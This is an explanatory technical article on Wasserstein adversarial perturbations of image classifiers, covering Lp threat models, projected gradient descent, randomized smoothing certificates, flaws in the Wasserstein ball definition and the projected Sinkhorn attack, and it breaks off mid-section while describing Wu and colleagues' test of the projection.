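# Wasserstein adversarial perturbations of images and certified defense by smoothing over pixel flows

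## Adversarial examples, certificates and randomized smoothing

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The best-studied target is the image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make the network mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Researchers usually measure such an alteration by how much the brightness of each pixel changes. The size of a Wasserstein adversarial perturbation is instead the amount of pixel intensity moved across the image, times the distance it travels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first defense against these perturbations that comes with a proof, built largely from existing tools for pixel-by-pixel changes.

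### Threat models and Lp norms

Whether a classifier is robust depends on what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make this explicit by giving each image a set of permitted perturbations, called the threat model. This set usually contains every change below some size, usually measured by an Lp norm.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker brightens every pixel by 0.1, and another brightens only the first pixel, by 0.4. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change.

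| Change to the four pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An L1 budget of 0.4 allows both changes, while an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the faint, spread-out one. On a real photograph, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or a thousand pixels to change by about 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale.

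None of the three norms depends on how far brightness moves across an image. If the image is a single bright dot, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the attacker moves the dot one place to the right, the change has L1 size 2, L2 size about 1.41 and L-infinity size 1. Moving the dot to the far end gives the same three numbers, whereas the Wasserstein distance grows with the distance moved. Shifts and rotations of a picture are familiar examples of this problem, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that guarantees stated in Lp norms are unlikely to cover them.

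### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class little weight. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, then projects, which means replacing the result with the nearest image in the permitted set, and repeats. For an L-infinity budget Mądry and colleagues write the update as

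x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and α = 0.04, a first pixel that starts at 0.20 might go to 0.24, then 0.28, then 0.32. The last value exceeds the budget, so the projection clips it to 0.30. Few projections take less computation than clipping, but for other threat models the projection can be the step that takes the most.

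PGD climbs to a local peak of the loss, and a higher peak may exist elsewhere in the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues looked for one by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks that use only gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that such attacks might miss isolated higher peaks.

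Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The inner problem is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to choose network weights that keep this worst loss low. The trainer runs PGD on the training images and fits the network to the results. In 2017 this gave more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 figure has since risen, and the strongest model in *Auto-ART* (2026) reaches 70.69% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a substantial drop even when robust networks are compared with conventionally trained ones of the same or similar architecture.

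### Broken defenses and the case for certificates

Adversarial training has held up better than most other defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient unusable or misleading. Some passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable derivative, and others randomized the input so that any one gradient was misleading. PGD failed against these defenses because it had no reliable gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed.

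The attacks needed only simple repairs. Against a cleaning step, the attacker runs the step normally on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true because a good cleaning step changes little. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such techniques to break six of the seven defenses completely and the other one partly. Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later evaluation that broke thirteen more defenses.

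This record arises because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to rule out every method. A list of failed attacks can't do that, because it leaves out methods nobody has invented yet.

A certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one image, that no permitted change within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest change that alters the answer, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack of size 0.8 succeeds and the certified radius is 0.3, the nearest such change is between 0.3 and 0.8 away. The gap between the two bounds is often wide.

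Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class but doesn't show that the predicted class is correct. A classifier can therefore mislabel an image that an attacker has already altered and still produce a valid certificate for it. So researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

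### Randomized smoothing

Proving anything about the inside of a large network is hard, so randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and relies on proofs about its behavior under noise.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived the method from differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation so that altering one record in a database can only slightly change the probability of any output. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records, which let them turn a privacy guarantee into one of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its present name and proved a larger certified radius without using privacy theory. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*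 (2026) describes the earlier radius as valid but loose and that of Cohen and colleagues as the first provably optimal radius.

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary network, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen and colleagues use Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ is the noise level.

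Nobody can compute the exact vote over infinitely many noise patterns, so the certificate relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count how often that class wins. The second batch has to be new because the class may have led the first partly by luck.

Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "cat". The true probability may be a little under 0.9, so the procedure works with a lower confidence bound, a figure computed so that it exceeds the true probability at most one time in a thousand. Here the bound is about 0.897. The certified radius in the L2 norm is then

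R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the lower bound and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so at σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.63. The same 90% majority from only 100 copies would give a bound of about 0.775 and a radius of 0.38. The classifier would be equally robust in both cases. The smaller sample just proves less.

If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. For example, a class with 50,300 votes out of 100,000 has a majority, but its lower bound is about 0.498, so it gets no certificate. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ.

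The formula treats all the other classes as a single class with probability at most 1 − p. This is pessimistic when several classes share the remainder. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that bounding the runner-up's probability separately can certify some images on which the top class has less than half the vote. The extra bounds need care, however, because they must all hold at once.

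The stability of a vote under noise has little to do with neural networks. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points around it, and when the image moves a little, the old and new clouds still overlap almost entirely. The base classifier's boundary may be so jagged that a tiny step flips its answer, but the smoothed classifier depends on the share of the cloud in each class, which cannot change faster than the cloud itself. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case for Gaussian noise is a base classifier whose boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's direction of movement. For that classifier the vote drops to exactly one half at distance R, so no larger radius can be certified from the vote alone.

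The proof behind randomized smoothing requires counting every noisy copy of the image, including any the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine copies out of ten, perhaps because the network was unsure of them, and gives 90% of the rest the same label. The probability that a copy is both kept and given the winning label is only 0.09, and the proof applies to this probability. Using 0.9 instead can give a false certificate, and for one published filter the paper reports label changes inside the supposedly safe radius.

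More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at L2 radius 0.5 with a classifier that was right on 67% of ordinary images. At radius 3.0 they certified at most 12%, with a classifier that was right on 44% of ordinary images. The base classifier has to recognize images with noise added, so they trained it on noisy images.

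Randomized smoothing is still widely used. Delattre and colleagues call it a leading approach to certification, but note a persistent gap between the robustness it proves and the robustness measured under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says its certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person cannot see. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the original method. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the time by sampling from an analytic approximation to the noisy network, with speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The main alternative uses an architecture that limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Its guarantees carry no failure probability, and Hu, Hu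 and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have scaled it to networks of one to two billion parameters.

### Laplace noise

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm. For the L1 norm Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace noise, whose density is

(1 / 2b) · exp(−|z| / b).

The Laplace density peaks sharply at zero and falls by the same proportion with every equal step outward. The scale b sets how quickly it falls, and the standard deviation σ is √2 · b.

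That constant proportion gives a simple bound. If the center of the noise shifts by s, then the distance from any point to the center changes by at most |s|, so the density at that point changes by a factor of at most exp(|s|/b). With independent noise on every pixel, the densities multiply and the exponents add. A shift of the whole image by L1 size ρ therefore changes the density at any noisy image by a factor of at most exp(ρ/b). Since this is true of each noisy image, it is true of any collection of them, such as all those that the base classifier calls a cat:

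P(event after the shift) ≤ exp(ρ/b) · P(event before the shift),

and the same inequality holds with "before" and "after" exchanged.

With b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 1.65. A class that gets 10% of the votes on the original image will get between 6.1% and 16.5% on the shifted one, for any network and any pixels the attacker chose. Gaussian noise has no such uniform factor, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails.

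The proof holds whatever the coordinates represent. Levine and Feizi keep the inequality and add the Laplace noise to the amounts of intensity that move between neighboring pixels.

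## The Wasserstein distance between images as a threat model

Levine and Feizi defend against a threat model that Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had proposed eight months earlier in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). The attacker changes an image by moving brightness from pixel to pixel. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much brightness moves and how far. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance, because it resembles the least work needed to rearrange piles of earth. Researchers often use it to compare whole datasets, but here it compares two images.

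### The definition

The Wasserstein distance compares two ways of arranging the same amount of material, so the first step is to divide each image by its total brightness. The pixel values of this normalized image sum to 1, so a value of 0.02 means that the pixel holds 2% of the image's brightness. Brightness treated as a quantity that can move between pixels is called pixel mass.

A transport plan is a table Π with one row and one column for every pixel. The entry Π(i, j) is the amount of mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. A plan that turns a normalized image x into another one, x′, has to meet these conditions:

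- No entry is negative.
- Row i sums to x(i), so all the mass at pixel i goes somewhere, even if it only stays where it is.
- Column j sums to x′(j), so every pixel ends up with the right amount.

A second table, the cost matrix C, holds the price of each route. C(i, j) is the ground distance, meaning the distance between the positions of pixels i and j. The cost of a plan is the mass on each route times the price of that route, summed over all routes, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

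W1(x, x′) = minimum over all valid Π of Σ Π(i, j) · C(i, j).

At least one valid plan always exists. Levine and Feizi give the example of sending x(i) · x′(j) from each pixel i to each pixel j, which meets all the conditions but usually has a far higher cost than necessary. Finding the lowest-cost plan is a linear program, meaning that it minimizes a linear cost under linear constraints. The program is large, since an MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and its table therefore has 784² = 614,656 entries.

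More than one optimal plan can turn a row of four pixels from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). One plan moves the mass in each of the first two pixels one step to the right, for a total mass times distance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Another leaves the second pixel alone and moves the first pixel's mass two steps, for a total of 0.5 × 2 = 1. No plan has a lower total, so W1 is 1.

W1 is a metric on normalized images. It is symmetric, it is zero only when the two images are identical, and the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If an attacker perturbs an image by 0.1 and then by another 0.2, the result is therefore at most 0.3 from the original.

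### The ground distance and the exponent

Papers differ in two details of the cost matrix, which are easy to confuse because both involve a choice between 1 and 2.

Papers differ in the ground distance they use to measure how far apart two pixels are. The L1 distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, while the L2 distance is the length of the straight line between the pixels. If two pixels are three columns and four rows apart, their L1 distance is 7 and their L2 distance is 5. Wong and colleagues use L2, as do Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. Levine and Feizi's proof needs L1. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, by Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), also uses L1.

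Converting between them is simple. The L1 ground distance is never smaller than the L2 one and never more than √2 times as large, with the extreme at a diagonal move, where one step across and one step down cost 2 instead of 1.41. Every transport plan obeys the same two bounds, and so does the cheapest plan:

W1 with L2 ground distance ≤ W1 with L1 ground distance ≤ √2 · W1 with L2 ground distance.

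A guarantee with radius 0.14 in the L1 version therefore has a radius of at least 0.099 in the L2 version. Levine and Feizi divide all their reported radii by √2 so that the guarantees apply to the attack of Wong and colleagues.

The p-Wasserstein distance raises each ground distance to the power p, weights it by the mass moved, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root of the total. If 10% of the mass moves three pixels, the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of 0.1 × 9, about 0.95. Squaring makes long moves count disproportionately more. In the four-pixel example, the squared total is 1 for two moves of one step and 2 for one move of two steps, so the two plans no longer tie.

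Wong and colleagues leave the root out of their definition, which makes no difference at p = 1. When they tried larger exponents, up to 5, the attack needed a larger radius to succeed, as expected, since the same movements then add more to the distance. All the experiments below use p = 1.

### What a Wasserstein ball contains

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within Wasserstein distance ε of it. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, 1% by ten pixels, or any combination in which the fractions multiplied by their distances add up to 0.1. On a handwritten digit whose total brightness equals that of 100 fully white pixels, the attacker can move the brightness of ten white pixels by one pixel. Because the radius is relative to the image's total mass, the same radius lets the attacker move more brightness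 in a bright photograph than in a mostly black digit.

The budget limits the total change to an image but barely restricts any single pixel. On the digit just described, turning one white pixel black by pushing its brightness into an empty neighbor takes a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. Wong and colleagues concluded from this that guarantees against Wasserstein attacks would need new techniques. Many of the certification methods available in 2019 began with an interval of possible values for each pixel and followed these intervals through the network, layer by layer. Even a small Wasserstein ball lets individual pixels reach their lowest or highest value, so the intervals become too wide to prove anything.

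Wong and colleagues use an image of six pixels to show how the Wasserstein ball differs from an Lp ball. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, because no mass travels far, but the largest possible change in the L-infinity norm, because pixels flip between black and white. Making every pixel grayer is a smaller change in the L-infinity norm, because each value changes only moderately, but a larger one in Wasserstein distance, because mass has to cross half the image. Both cases can be worked out numerically for a row of three white pixels followed by three black ones.

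| Change to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | L-infinity | L2 | W1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift by one pixel: (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Uniform gray: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The shift is twice as large as the graying in the L-infinity norm, but two thirds as large in W1. The contrast grows with the width of the picture. In a row of 28 pixels with a white left half, the shift still has a W1 distance of 1, since all the mass moves one step, but the graying has a W1 distance of 7, since half the mass moves 14 steps. The L-infinity sizes stay at 1 for the shift and 0.5 for the graying.

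### The L1 distance is at most twice W1

The two ways of measuring are not entirely independent. For normalized images, Levine and Feizi prove that

L1 distance between x and x′ ≤ 2 · W1(x, x′).

The proof takes an optimal transport plan and ignores the mass that stays in place, which adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance. Let M be the amount of mass that moves. Each unit of moving mass lowers the value of one pixel and raises the value of another, so it adds at most 2 to the L1 distance, which is therefore at most 2M. Each unit also travels at least one pixel, whichever Lp norm serves as the ground distance, so the Wasserstein distance is at least M. The L1 distance is therefore at most twice the Wasserstein distance.

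Equality is possible, with the L1 distance exactly twice W1. If all the mass of an image is on one pixel and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel, one value falls by 0.5 and the other rises by 0.5. The L1 distance is then 1, and W1 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The inequality is loose when mass travels further than one pixel, or when a pixel both loses and receives mass. The one-pixel shift in the table above is an example of the second case. After normalization, its L1 distance is only 2/3, far below the limit of 2 · W1 = 2, because the two middle white pixels receive as much mass as they lose.

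The L1 distance also bounds W1 from above, but only weakly. Some transport plan moves an amount of mass equal to only half the L1 distance, and no mass can travel farther than the distance between opposite corners of the image. On a 28 × 28 image with L1 ground distance, that is 54 steps, so W1 is at most 27 times the L1 distance. Two digits with an L1 distance of 0.2 may be anywhere from 0.1 to 5.4 apart in W1.

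The inequality gives a crude Wasserstein certificate. If a classifier's prediction provably stays the same under every change of L1 size up to 0.2 in the normalized image, it also stays the same under every change of Wasserstein size up to 0.1. Levine and Feizi treat this certificate as the baseline for a defense designed specifically for Wasserstein perturbations.

### Brightness, clipping and a repaired definition

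*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the definition so far, which ignores overall brightness. Dividing every pixel of an image by 30 leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the dimmed image is zero. Yet the dimmed image is almost black, with its white pixels at about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. When Hu and colleagues dimmed the MNIST test images in this way, the network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them.

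This is more of a problem for the written definition than for the earlier experiments. Wong and colleagues' attack always multiplied its result by the original image's total brightness, so it never dimmed the image, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint was implicit in the attack. A classifier that receives only normalized images would also be immune, since the original and a darker copy would give it the same input. But anyone who took the definition literally would have called a network robust even though it fails on a darker copy of the same image.

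The other problem is that an attack can move so much mass onto a pixel that its value exceeds 1, the value for white. Lp attacks usually clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which brings the clipped pixels closer to their original values and so keeps the image inside the Lp ball. But clipping can push an image outside the Wasserstein ball.

A row of ten pixels has values (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2), which sum to 2. An attacker with a Wasserstein budget of 0.15 moves 0.3 from the first pixel to the second. This shifts 15% of the mass by one step, which uses the whole budget, and raises the second pixel to 1.2. Clipping that pixel to 1 lowers the total to 1.8. The last pixel still has value 0.2, but its share of the total rises from 10% to 11.1%, as if some mass had moved across the whole row. The Wasserstein distance from the original is now about 0.206, more than a third over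 the budget.

In the early experiments, clipping rarely pushed an image over the Wasserstein budget because the attack was weak. According to Hu and colleagues, the attack often used less than half of the budget. A stronger attack uses the full budget, and when Hu and colleagues combined one with the original projection and clipping, the resulting images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and some by more than 200%.

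Wu and colleagues define the distance only between images of equal total mass, without normalizing, and express the budget as a share of that mass. Clipping removes mass, so their distance to a clipped image is undefined. They added a final correction step that brings an attacked image back into the valid range without losing mass or exceeding the budget. The correction made a large difference on MNIST, where many pixels are already white and part of the attack's apparent success had come from making pixels brighter than white. At radius 0.1, an ordinary network kept 42.6% accuracy against their strongest attack without the correction and 63.4% with it.

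Hu and colleagues repair the definition by adding both requirements to it. Their ball around an image x is

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W1(x, x′) ≤ ε, x′ has the same total brightness as x, and every pixel of x′ is between 0 and 1 }.

The repaired ball no longer contains dimmed copies, so changes in lighting need a separate threat model. Some other changes now require moving brightness farther, because the attacker can move it only to pixels that aren't already at full brightness. To darken a pixel in the middle of a thick white stroke, the attacker has to push the brightness to the edge of the stroke. A completely white image can't change at all. Since the repaired ball lies inside the old one, a certificate for the old ball also holds for the repaired one.

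For color images, the attacker may move mass between pixels but only within a color channel, so red can't turn into green. The channels can move independently, so a pixel can change color by losing red to the left and blue to the right. Wong and colleagues introduced this rule, and later work kept it, partly because it reduces the problem to several single-channel images.

But the papers combine the color channels differently. Hu and colleagues normalize each channel separately and add the three distances. Levine and Feizi normalize the image as a whole, so each channel counts in proportion to its share of the brightness. If the three channels are equally bright and the attacker moves all the red by one pixel, the first definition gives a distance of 1 and the second gives 1/3. The two definitions agree for grayscale images, but radii for color images are comparable only between papers that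 use the same convention.

### Does the distance suit natural changes?

The argument for the Wasserstein distance is that it matches how images change in the real world. Wong and colleagues wrote that it naturally covers scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. Levine and Feizi add that moving brightness a short distance is harder to notice than moving it far.

As visual evidence, Wong and colleagues also showed that their Wasserstein perturbations of digits followed the shape of the digit, while L-infinity perturbations disturbed the black background as well. Wu and colleagues dispute that the distance causes this difference. Wong and colleagues had used an approximate attack with an added term that favors spreading mass over many routes. Wu and colleagues found that with little or none of this term, the perturbations became sparse and moved only a few pixels, and that increasing it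 brought the shapes back. A perturbation that is small in Wasserstein distance therefore need not look natural.

Hu and colleagues tested this motivation more directly. They shifted, rotated and blurred all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the Wasserstein distance between each original and its altered version. They then compared an ordinary network with one they had adversarially trained against their own, stronger Wasserstein attack. Shifts are given as percentages of the image width, and blur size is the width of the averaging window in pixels.

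| Change | MNIST: W1 cost | MNIST: ordinary network | MNIST: Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10: W1 cost | CIFAR-10: ordinary network | CIFAR-10: Wasserstein-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 92.8% | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8% | 91.2% | 1.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3% | 49.3% | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5% | 91.0% | 0.8 | 91.6% | 82.8% |
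| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9% | 79.1% | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 1.6 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The distances partly support the motive for this threat model. When a digit's shift grows from 5% to 20% of the image width, the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion, from 1.0 to 4.2. The L2 distance only doubles, from 5.2 to 10.3, because once a stroke no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further hardly changes the pixel-by-pixel difference.

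In absolute terms, however, natural changes have large Wasserstein distances. A 5% shift is little more than one pixel, but it moves nearly all the mass, so its distance is about 1.0. Wong and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a radius of only 0.1. A ball large enough to include a barely visible shift therefore has about ten times the radius at which that network already fails almost completely.

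Hu and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein training rarely helps against these changes and count blur on CIFAR-10 as the only effective case. For the mildest blur, training raises accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5%. Their figures also show a gain of 6.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20°, though for nearly everything else the trained network does worse than the ordinary one. This is partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and on shifted CIFAR-10 images the ordinary network left almost no room for improvement. But on MNIST the trained network also loses more accuracy from rotation, falling 13.7 points at 20° compared with 7 for the ordinary network.

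Hu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that adversarial training doesn't protect the network out to a large enough radius. A better method that did should also make the network robust to shifts and rotations, since these changes lie inside the larger ball. Their measurements fit this explanation. At a radius of about 1.0, the Wasserstein distance of a 5% shift, the trained MNIST network keeps only 14% accuracy under attack.

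The same network classifies 91.2% of the digits correctly after a real 5% shift. The worst change at that distance is therefore far more harmful than the natural one, which favors the second explanation, that the Wasserstein ball contains too much. A defender who expects shifts and rotations can add shifted and rotated pictures to the training set, which works well for such a narrow set of changes. With a Wasserstein ball, the defender doesn't have to guess which changes will occur, but the network has to withstand every rearrangement of mass within the budget, and a camera would produce almost none of these.

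Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the ball to smooth movements. In a shift all the mass moves in the same direction, in a rotation neighboring pixels move almost alike, and in a blur the mass spreads out evenly from each point. One could therefore limit how much the movements within a transport plan vary around their average:

Σ Π(i, j) · |j − i|² − | Σ Π(i, j) · (j − i) |²,

where j − i is the arrow from the old position to the new one. For a pure shift every arrow is the same and this quantity is zero, however far the picture moves. The trouble is that the limit is not convex, meaning that a blend of two permitted plans may not be permitted, and the existing algorithms depend on convexity. Hu and colleagues left the problem open.

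They also note that Wong and colleagues, to save computation, let mass move only within a 5-by-5 window around each pixel. These attacks therefore cannot shift an image by more than two pixels, whatever their radius, while a 10% shift of an MNIST digit is 2.8 pixels.

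## How Wasserstein attacks are computed

An attacker can run projected gradient descent inside a Wasserstein ball much as inside an Lp ball, changing only the projection step. Projection onto an L-infinity ball clips each pixel separately, but projection onto a Wasserstein ball has to adjust pixels together, because brightness that leaves one pixel must arrive at another. Even checking whether an image lies inside the ball requires solving for the optimal transport plan.

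### The size of the projection problem

Call the original normalized image x, the image after the gradient step w, and the projected image z. The attacker looks for the image z and the transport plan Π that minimize

½ · Σ (w(j) − z(j))²,

where Π has to carry x to z at a total cost of at most ε. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear. Standard software can solve quadratic programs, but with n pixels this one has n² unknowns in the transport plan alone. That is 614,656 for an MNIST digit. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three color channels has 150,528 values, and a full table for it would have about 23 billion entries, too many for the memory of most graphics processors. Projected gradient descent also has to solve the problem again after every step, often hundreds of times per image.

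### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection affordable by solving a slightly different problem. They minimize

½ · Σ (w(j) − z(j))² + γ · Σ Π(i, j) · log Π(i, j)

under the same constraints. The second sum is the negative entropy of the plan. It is lower when the plan spreads mass over many routes, so the new problem favors spread-out plans, and the entropy weight γ sets how strongly. They used 1/1000 on MNIST and 1/3000 on CIFAR-10. The idea goes back to Marco Cuturi, who in 2013 used the same term to approximate Wasserstein distances quickly with an older matrix algorithm, the Sinkhorn iteration.

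With the entropy term, the best plan has a simple form:

Π(i, j) = exp(α(i)) · exp(−ψ · C(i, j) − 1) · exp(β(j)).

Here α, β and ψ are dual variables, numbers that enforce the constraints. For each pixel i, α(i) makes row i of the plan sum to the pixel's mass, and for each pixel j, β(j) makes column j sum to the pixel's value in the projected image. The single number ψ penalizes transport distance. At ψ = 2, every extra pixel of distance multiplies an entry of the plan by exp(−2), about 0.14. The problem for an MNIST digit now has 784 + 784 + 1 = 1,569 unknowns.

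The algorithm starts from arbitrary values and updates α, β and ψ in turn, holding the others fixed. The update for α is

α(i) = log x(i) − log Σ exp(−ψ · C(i, j) − 1) · exp(β(j)),

with the sum running over j. It rescales each row so that the plan sends out exactly the mass available at pixel i. The ordinary Sinkhorn iteration has the same step.

The update for β has to take into account that the projected image is itself unknown. It solves

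exp(β(j)) · Σ exp(α(i) − ψ · C(i, j) − 1) = w(j) − γ · β(j),

where the sum runs over i. The left side is the mass that the plan delivers to pixel j, and the right side is the value of that pixel in the projected image. Since β(j) appears both inside and outside an exponential, ordinary algebra cannot isolate it, but a standard function called Lambert W gives the answer.

No formula gives the best ψ directly, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the objective to estimate where its peak lies:

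ψ(new) = ψ + t · (Σ Π(i, j) · C(i, j) − ε) / Σ Π(i, j) · C(i, j)².

The step size t is normally 1, and the algorithm halves it as needed to keep ψ from going negative. Suppose the budget is 0.10, the current plan has a transport cost of 0.13, and the sum in the denominator is 0.15. Then ψ rises by 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, which shrinks every one-pixel move by 18% and every two-pixel move by 33% before the next rescaling. If the transport cost is below the budget, ψ falls.

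When the values stop changing, the projected image is

z(j) = w(j) − γ · β(j).

This image is inside the Wasserstein ball because the plan that produces it stays within the budget. The only effect of the approximation is that another image in the ball may be closer to w.

### Local transport

Each round of updates still processes the whole n × n table, so its running time grows as O(n²), where n is the number of pixels. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a k × k window around its starting pixel. Each row of the plan then has at most k² entries, and the time per round falls to O(nk²). With 5 × 5 windows, an MNIST digit needs 784 × 25 = 19,600 entries, about a thirtieth of the full table. Any image the attacker finds this way is still valid under the unrestricted definition, because removing the restriction cannot increase the Wasserstein distance.

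On CIFAR-10, the algorithm typically took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each to project a batch of 100 images. At that speed, 400 gradient steps take about four to five minutes per batch. Windows larger than 5 by 5 made little difference to the attack's success. Windows of 3 by 3 weakened the attack, and a network trained for provable L-infinity robustness on MNIST kept 41% accuracy even at a radius of 1.83.

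### The results of 2019

Wong and colleagues began each attack with a small radius and enlarged it until the network's classification changed. On MNIST, attacks with a radius of 0.5 fooled an ordinary network on half the test images, and attacks with a radius of 1 fooled it on 94%. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification, which often stops MNIST attacks easily, helped only slightly. Attacks needed a much larger radius to cause the same error rate in the network with provable L-infinity robustness, but its accuracy also eventually fell to zero.

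Classifiers of color photographs were far more fragile. Attacks of radius 0.01 made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify a quarter of the images, and at radius 0.1 its accuracy fell to 3%. At the same radius, the accuracy of a smaller network trained for provable robustness to L-infinity changes of 2/255 dropped only from 66% to 61%, although it had not been trained on Wasserstein attacks.

Adversarial training seemed to work well. To save time, Wong and colleagues trained against a shorter attack of at most 50 steps. They let the radius grow during each attack so that the network would not learn to resist attacks only up to one fixed radius. The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 80.7% of unaltered images and 76% of test images attacked at a radius of 0.1.

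### Why the approximate projection weakened the attack

All these accuracies are upper bounds, because a better attack might find adversarial images that projected Sinkhorn misses. Wu and colleagues tested the projection without a neural network. They generated two random images of 400 pixels whose Wasserstein distance was 0.797, and projected one onto balls around the other.

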